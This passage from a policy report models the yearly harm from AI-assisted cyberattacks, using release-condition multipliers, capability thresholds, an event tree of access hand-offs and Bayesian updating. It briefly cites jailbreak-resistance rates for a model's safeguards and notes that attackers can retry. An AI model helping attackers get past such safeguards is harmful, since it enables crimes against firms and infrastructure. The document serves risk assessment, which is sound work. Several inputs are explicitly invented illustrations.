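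Anterola and colleagues recognise that they are comparing a yearly total with a limit for one incident, and say they use $1 billion only as an order of magnitude. A developer would do better to report both the expected harm per year and the yearly chance of an incident causing more than $1 billion in harm. The expected harm would mostly reflect crimes against individuals and ordinary firms, while the chance of such a large incident would be closer to what SB 53 describes.

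### Who can use the model

Anterola and colleagues compare release conditions by multiplying the harm from each tier of attackers by a number for how much of the model's help those attackers would still get. Public access through an API, which lets other software use the model, counts as 1.

| Release condition | Multiplier for AT1 | Multiplier for AT5 | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | 2 | $135.8 billion |
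| Public API | 1 | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public API with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.45 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 | 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

Vetting excludes hobbyists much more effectively than states, which can set up a convincing front company, so it changes which attackers cause the most harm. With public access, AT1 and AT2 cause 73% of the added harm, but with vetting, AT3 alone causes about half of the added harm that remains.

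How a model is released can affect the estimated harm more than how capable it is. On these assumptions, GPT-5.5 with safety filters would add about $33 billion a year in harm. Mythos Preview is more capable, but would add $0.32 billion a year, about a hundredth as much, if only vetted users had access.

These multipliers are the authors' own guesses, and they cite no evidence for them. They do suggest how a developer could replace them with measurements:

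**multiplier = access × ability kept × speed allowed × chance of escaping detection + leakage**

Suppose 20% of attackers get an account, the filters leave them half of the model's ability, usage limits halve their speed, and they have a 30% chance of escaping detection. Multiplying these gives 1.5%, although no single safeguard is especially strict. If stolen accounts or a stolen copy of the model added 1 percentage point, the result would be 2.5%. It would also be 2.5% if the attackers who got past vetting were also better at hiding and escaped detection half the time.

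In OpenAI's published tests of attempts to get round Astra's safeguards, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Using the other 8.5% as the multiplier for a Mythos-level model would give estimated harm of $5.8 billion a year, well above the limit. The true multiplier could be lower because OpenAI also uses separate filters and investigates accounts, or higher because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. OpenAI would need to publish how many attackers eventually get useful help, and how much help they get, before anyone could compare its safeguards with the 1.5% target.

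The multiplier for open weights may be too low because it covers only one year. A developer can withdraw an API or improve its filters, but cannot recall a downloaded model. However, defenders gradually fix the flaws an open model can find, which is why some respondents to GovAI's survey favoured giving them a head start.

Restricting a model also has drawbacks that the table leaves out. OpenAI acknowledged that limiting Astra's cyber abilities would block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). That work can be valuable. CNA reports that, according to OpenAI, its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious unknown flaws in Firefox, and that the model helped write exploits for 588 previously unknown flaws in Linux. Anterola and colleagues count no defensive benefit in their main estimate. If AI defences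 cancelled half of the added harm from AT1 and AT2, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. If they cancelled all of it, $18.25 billion would remain, so public access would still far exceed the limit.

Finally, one developer's restrictions may only send attackers to other companies' models. If a tenth of the attackers it shut out could do just as well with those, the public would avoid at most 90% of the harm, even if the developer met its own 1.5% target. This is the best argument for a threshold that all companies share.

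### Setting the trigger

Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold for every company based on a model's capabilities rather than dollars. A model would need extra safeguards once it could complete The Last Ones from start to finish with a budget of 100 million tokens. They add higher levels for finding unknown flaws and for attacking hardened targets without human help, since a model may be good at one and not the other.

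They would apply the rule only when the lower end of the confidence interval for the completion rate is above zero, so that a single lucky run doesn't decide the matter. This doesn't work because, with the method they chose, any success puts the lower end above zero, so the condition only requires one completed run. One success in ten, for example, gives a lower end of about 0.25%.

That rule may still be sensible, since missing a dangerous model is probably worse than a false alarm, but its result depends heavily on the number of runs. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten runs and a 92% chance in 50. A stricter rule, requiring the lower end of the interval to be above 5%, would need three successes in ten runs. A model that succeeds 20% of the time would fall short of that about two-thirds of the time. A shared threshold should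 therefore specify a fairly large number of runs in advance.

The main argument for capability thresholds is that an outsider can repeat the test. Two institutes that run the same model on the same network should get similar results. Two teams estimating its expected harm could easily differ by a factor of ten, and a company that wanted to release the model could choose the assumptions that allowed it. The total above ranges from $52 billion to $164 billion after just two changes to the treatment of success rates. However, the Frontier Model Forum notes that the companies haven't agreed on what counts as "significant" help or a well-protected target, so a company could also interpret a capability threshold in its own favor.

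An expected-harm threshold can account for factors a test score leaves out, such as the release condition. It also remains useful after every leading model has crossed the capability thresholds. OpenAI has no cyber level above Critical, so Astra and a successor twice as dangerous would get the same rating.

For now, developers should use a capability test to decide when they must act, and an estimate of expected harm to choose among release conditions. Anterola and colleagues also recommend using harm estimates to help set capability thresholds, but warn against treating their own figures as a release rule. Estimating the harm under each release condition requires company data, such as how often false identities pass its checks and how often banned users return. Independent auditors could check these figures, but no existing body can demand them from every company or penalise a company for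 missing a shared threshold.

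## Joining the stages into one model

Suppose someone breaks into a small payment company and sells the access to a stronger gang, which then stops card payments at thousands of shops. None of the models described so far covers that whole path. A developer could join them with existing methods, and the combined model would help show which stages matter most, but its final estimate would be uncertain by at least a factor of ten in either direction.

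### What the models cover

The table compares the models by the five ways a small attack can lead to large harm: hitting more victims, hitting better-defended victims, selling access to a stronger group, spreading a worm, and hitting a victim that many others depend on.

| Model | Attackers | Targets | Source of the numbers | Routes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues | OC1 to OC5, in separate scenarios | Small firms to major electricity companies | Past incidents, nine experts, simulated experts | More victims; better-defended victims in part; sold access roughly |
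| Rodriguez and colleagues | A skilled specialist repeating 13 major attacks | The victims of those attacks | Ten experts' cost estimates | None directly, though lower costs could lead to more or larger victims |
| Halstead and Righetti | TA1 to TA5 | Any computer with the flaw | Past worms, the authors' judgement, a survey | Worms |
| Anterola and colleagues | AT1 to AT5 | Individuals to national infrastructure | A global cost estimate, the authors' assumptions, one AISI test | More victims; attacks through suppliers in one row |
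| Inoperability model | None | Whole industries | Trade figures | A victim that others depend on, once its outage has begun |

The models mostly lack links between attackers, or between the victim and everyone else. Anterola and colleagues include attacks through suppliers, but only by their second-highest tier of attackers, so they leave out a hobbyist who happens to break into an important supplier. Halstead and Righetti treat each class of attackers separately, so their model can't represent a gang selling an exploit to a hobbyist. The inoperability model estimates how an outage spreads, but it doesn't include attackers, so it can't account for AI helping them.

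None of these models lets one year's successes attract more attackers the next year, although Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this would probably happen.

### An event tree

An event tree starts with one kind of event, such as a break-in, and follows what could happen next, with a probability at each branch. It is a standard method in risk analysis, and Murray and colleagues build pieces of such trees into their Bayesian networks. The tree below uses existing methods but is not a published model, and all of its inputs are invented. The last two columns show what happens if AI doubles three of those inputs.

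| Step | Input | Result per year | Input with AI | Result per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual attackers | 10,000 | | 10,000 | |
| Firms each one breaches in a year | 0.2 | 2,000 breaches | 0.4 | 4,000 breaches |
| Share of those firms that run or supply critical systems | 1% | 20 | 1% | 40 |
| Share of that access that passes to a group able to go further | 10% | 2 attempts | 20% | 8 attempts |
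| Share of those attempts that cause disruption | 5% | 0.1 events | 10% | 0.8 events |

An average of 0.1 events a year means one event every ten years. If the events are independent of each other, the chance of at least one in a given year is:

**chance of at least one event = 1 − e^(−expected events)**

Here *e* is about 2.718. The chance of at least one event is 9.5% with 0.1 expected events and 55% with 0.8. The chance rises only about sixfold when the expected number rises eightfold, because more of the events fall in the same year as another.

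To estimate harm, the developer would add up the damage from each disruption, including other companies' losses. If every event cost $2.55 billion, as the Jaguar Land Rover attack did, expected harm would rise from about $255 million to $2 billion a year, even though no single stage would have changed by more than a factor of two.

In the tree, disruption happens only after access is passed to a stronger group, but disruption caused by the individual attacker may matter more. In the original version, access to 18 of the 20 critical firms is never passed on. If the individual attacker, or a mistake by the attacker's agent, caused a disruption at 1% of those 18, that would add 0.18 events a year, nearly twice as many as the stronger groups cause. Worms would also need a separate branch, since they don't depend on anyone choosing or selling a victim.

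### The market in network access

The share of access that passes to another group is one of the few inputs with real data behind it. Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, found such a handoff in 9% of its 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The 9% doesn't directly support the tree's 10%, because it covers only investigated cases and the tree's figure is a share of all breaches at critical firms.

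Investigators could greatly overestimate how common hand-offs of access are. Suppose attackers pass their access to a second group in 40 of 2,000 breaches, or 2%. Suppose also that half of those 40 victims call investigators, because the second group did serious damage, and that a tenth of the other 1,960 victims do. Investigators would then see 20 hand-offs in 216 cases and report a share of 9%, more than four times the true share.

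Hand-offs matter more in ransomware than in other attacks. Kutscher reports in *M-Trends 2026* that an earlier compromise was the way in for 30% of the ransomware attacks Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 15% in 2024. For intrusions of all kinds, the figure was 10%. A developer should therefore use a different share of hand-offs for ransomware gangs than for spies or saboteurs.

Payments to brokers give a rough estimate of the number of sales. Chainalysis traced about $14 million to them in 2025, the same as in earlier years, according to The Record. At the 2026 average price of $439 reported by Darkweb IQ, a cybercrime prevention firm, that would buy about 32,000 accesses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market* gives an average asking price of just over $2,700 on three criminal forums in late 2024, which would imply about 5,000 sales.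 Even if the tree's individuals passed on 10% of their breaches, they would make only 200 hand-offs a year. The tree therefore either covers a small part of the market or has far too few breaches.

More sales of access don't necessarily mean a proportionate rise in danger. Darkweb IQ describes an oversupply of access that is cheap but of limited use. If AI mainly helped beginners produce more of this access, the breach rate could double while the number of attempts by stronger groups hardly changed.

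Prices are also a poor guide to a victim's importance. The brokers in the forum study justified their prices by the victim's revenue, which is low for a small company even if it processes payments for thousands of pharmacies. The price data are unreliable too. Stingrai's *Dark Web Data Pricing 2026* (2026) reports that the average asking price in the same research series jumped to $113,275 in the second half of 2025, after criminals moved between forums. A single listing at $11 million among 99 at $2,700 would produce a similar average, so a model should use medians where possible.

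Much of the trade may no longer be visible. The security company ZeroFox (2026) found fewer public listings in early 2026 than a year earlier, but thinks the market has matured rather than shrunk. This fits Mandiant's finding that the people who break in now often install the second group's malware themselves, without a forum sale. The median time from break-in to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

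That change affects the structure of the tree as well as its numbers. If 30% of victims could spot and remove an intruder within eight hours, they would once have stopped many hand-offs, and a modeller could place detection between the two steps. With a 22-second gap, those victims would have to stop the second group after it arrived.

AI doesn't seem to explain the growth in hand-offs. The share of cases with a hand-off more than doubled in three years, yet Kutscher writes that Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. A developer that credited the whole rise to AI would therefore overstate AI's uplift. AI could even reverse the trend, since an individual whose agent can finish an attack has less reason to share the proceeds.

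### What breaks the arithmetic

Multiplying the steps is a reasonable first estimate, but the formula for the chance of at least one event assumes that events are independent, and real attacks cluster. The three flaws that attackers exploited most often in Mandiant's 2025 investigations were all in business software that many companies use. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before a fix existed, and at least three more used it afterwards. One of them deployed ransomware.

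Suppose disruptions always came in groups of five because of a shared flaw. With an average of 0.1 disruptions a year, the chance of any disruption in a given year would be about 2% instead of 9.5%, but five critical companies would fail together. A developer can represent this by treating the flaw as one event that hits many companies, as insurers do with the failure of a cloud provider.

Attackers also learn from their attempts. At two attempts a year, stronger groups make 20 in ten years, and with a constant 5% chance of success they succeed once on average. If each attempt raised the chance of the next by one percentage point, they would succeed about three times. Learning is likely to be fastest where many sites use the same equipment, as the French supermarkets did.

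Defenders also respond, which may affect steps that seem unrelated. In the ransomware game that Laszka and colleagues analyse, companies can invest in backups. If backups made more victims refuse to pay, gangs would have less reason to buy access. If the share passed on fell from 10% to 5% as a result, the tree would produce half as many disruptions, even though no company had become harder to break into.

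The game has only one attacker, however, and none of the models in the table simulates attackers who compete or trade with each other. Such a simulation could give each attacker a budget and a skill level, then let them choose whether to extort a victim, sell the access or give up. It could show whether cheaper break-ins lead to more large attacks or just lower prices for access. It would need assumptions about how criminals make these choices, and there is little data to base them on.

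The most serious problem is that one mistake can affect several steps. Suppose the 90% interval for each of the tree's five inputs runs from a third of its central value to three times that value. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the result ranges from about 0.009 to 1.2 events a year, or a 1% to 69% chance of at least one event in a year. But a developer that overrates AI agents may get the breach rate, the share passed on and the chance of disruption all wrong in the same direction. If those three errors always moved together, the range would widen to between 0.003 and 3.8 events a year, or a 0.3% to 98% chance.

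### The Berkeley network

A Bayesian network like SaferAI's can allow for these shared mistakes. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, proposes using such networks to decide when a model's risk is too high. The paper criticises companies' current thresholds as yes-or-no cut-offs, under which a model that falls just short counts as safe. The network would instead give a probability for each of four risk levels (low, medium, high and intolerable), and new evidence would change those probabilities.

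Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its new model has doubled the three inputs in the tree, and a 50% chance that it has changed none of them. The expected number of events is 0.8 if the inputs have doubled and 0.1 if they haven't, which averages to 0.45. The developer then gets a test result that is four times as likely if the inputs have doubled than if they haven't. This raises the chance that they have doubled to 80%, and the expected number of events to 0.66. One test changes the estimates of all three inputs because they depend on the same AI model.

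Jackson and colleagues use phishing as their case study. In their network, whether an employee opens a malicious message depends on factors such as how well the AI writes and how well the company filters email. They don't give a full set of numbers, but they cite experiments that could provide some. In one, 54% of people clicked when sent automated messages based on public information about them. Messages by human experts did about as well, while ordinary phishing got 12% to click.

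In an invented update that uses those two rates, a developer starts with a 20% chance that its new model writes expert-level messages. It therefore expects about 20% of recipients to click (0.2 × 54% + 0.8 × 12%). It sends test messages to ten volunteers, and four click. Four clicks in ten are about 8.4 times as likely at a true rate of 54% as at 12%:

**new odds = old odds × 8.4 = (0.2 / 0.8) × 8.4 = 2.1**

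Odds of 2.1 to 1 are a probability of about 68%, which raises the expected click rate to 40%. Ten volunteers are enough to double the estimate because the two possible rates are far apart. If the choice were between 12% and 20%, four clicks would raise the estimate much less.

Defences can outweigh that change. In the same experiment, an AI model recognised about 97% of phishing messages without flagging any genuine ones. Such a filter would let fewer than 3% of the messages through, and at a click rate of 54%, only 1.5% of the intended recipients would click. Attackers would probably rewrite their messages until more got past the filter, so a real company should expect a worse result.

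Even doubling the click rate would have little effect on the tree as a whole. Kutscher reports that email phishing was the entry point for 6% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, compared with 32% for exploits and 11% for phone phishing. If phishing emails worked twice as often and everything else stayed the same, breaches would increase by about 6%, and expected disruptions would rise from 0.1 to 0.106 a year. The effect could be larger at small firms that never hire an investigator. Jackson and colleagues warn that security companies may overstate threats such as phishing to increase demand.

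The network can also combine expert judgement with data by treating an expert's opinion as if it came from a certain number of cases. Suppose an expert thinks attackers pass on 10% of access, and the developer gives this opinion the weight of 20 cases, counting two of them as hand-offs. The developer then studies 30 real breaches and finds nine hand-offs. The new estimate is 11 in 50, or 22%. With a weight of 200 cases, the estimate would be only about 13%. Because the weight can change the estimate this much, the developer should choose it before seeing the data.

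A network is only as accurate as the descriptions people enter into it. Jackson and colleagues call the person who extorted 17 organisations a criminal "with limited technical skills", but Anthropic's evidence about that person's skill is mixed. Entering the case as proof that a novice can run such a campaign would raise the estimated number of capable attackers for every later step. It would be safer to enter a probability that the attacker was a novice.

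### Checking the model

A developer could test the model on past years, for example by building it using only data up to the end of 2024 and comparing its predictions with what happened in 2025. If the model had assumed that the share of ransomware attacks that begin with an earlier compromise would stay at 15%, it would have missed the rise to 30%. A good match would be only weak evidence that the model had AI's effect right, because it might have reached the correct total by overestimating that effect and underestimating the growth of the access market.

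Phishing research has a small example of such a test. Jackson and colleagues describe an earlier model of AI's effects in which AI matched human experts, at a click rate of 30%, only under optimistic assumptions about its abilities. In the later experiment, AI matched experts at a click rate of 54%. The two figures come from different settings, but they suggest that the earlier model's central case was too cautious.

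Murray and colleagues suggest comparing a model's predictions with yearly losses from cybercrime. If the model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and losses don't change, its inputs need review. The comparison could expose a very large error, as long as the loss estimates use the same method every year. It would rarely expose an error of 20% or 30%, since nobody knows the total cost of cybercrime that precisely.

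They also tried an easier check on the people who review their inputs. They secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities in a scenario, along with the reasons given for them, and sent the scenario to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. A developer could easily repeat this with more reviewers. The check tests whether experts notice implausible numbers, so numbers that are plausible but wrong could still get past them.

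Next, the developer should find out which inputs most affect the result. In the simple tree, doubling any input doubles the number of events, so the inputs with the widest ranges matter most. Halstead and Righetti's survey suggests there are between 10,000 and 100,000 individual professionals, and that range alone takes the result from 0.1 events a year to one. Once the tree includes the 0.18 events that the individuals cause themselves, however, doubling the share of access passed on would raise the total by only 29%, from 0.28 to 0.36.

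The same calculation can set limits for individual steps. To keep the yearly chance of a disruption below 20% in the simple tree, a developer could accept up to about 0.22 expected disruptions a year. If stronger groups made two attempts a year, their success rate could be as high as 11%. If they made four, the limit would fall to under 6%. An evaluator could then look for evidence that a new model had pushed the success rate past the limit, without waiting for a disaster.

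Waiting for disasters would teach the developer in the earlier example very little. It gives a 50% chance to AI having doubled the three inputs. A year without a disruption would lower this only to 33%, and three such years to 11%. By then, several newer models would have replaced the one it was trying to assess.

Near misses give much faster feedback because they are more common. The original tree predicts that individuals will get into about 20 critical firms a year, and the version with AI predicts 40. If the true average were 20, a count of 40 or more would happen less than once in 10,000 years. One year of good records could therefore show whether the breach rate had doubled, even if no breach led to a disruption.

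Each record should give the furthest step the attacker reached and what stopped them. At the Monterrey water utility, for example, the attacker found a route to the control systems but could not get past a password. The records should also include Australia's unreachable firewall, on the branch for accidents. AI developers, security companies and utilities each see different near misses, so they would need to use the same definitions and avoid counting one case twice.

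The developer should update the model after each major AI release, including those by other companies. At each release, it could publish predictions, such as the number of breaches and the share with a hand-off, and compare them with the records a few months later. Brokers' income may give an earlier warning. BeInCrypto reports that, according to Chainalysis, jumps in that income tend to come about 30 days before rises in ransom payments and the number of victims named on leak sites. But brokers also buy from each other, and a hand-off without a sale leaves no separate payment to trace.

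If attackers change how they work, the model's structure will need to change as well as its numbers. A tree drawn in 2022 would have allowed hours between the break-in and the hand-off, and would have had no branch for an agent that breaks a firewall by mistake. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend regularly reviewing both a network's structure and its probabilities. A sensible rule would be to add a branch whenever a real incident follows a path missing from the tree.
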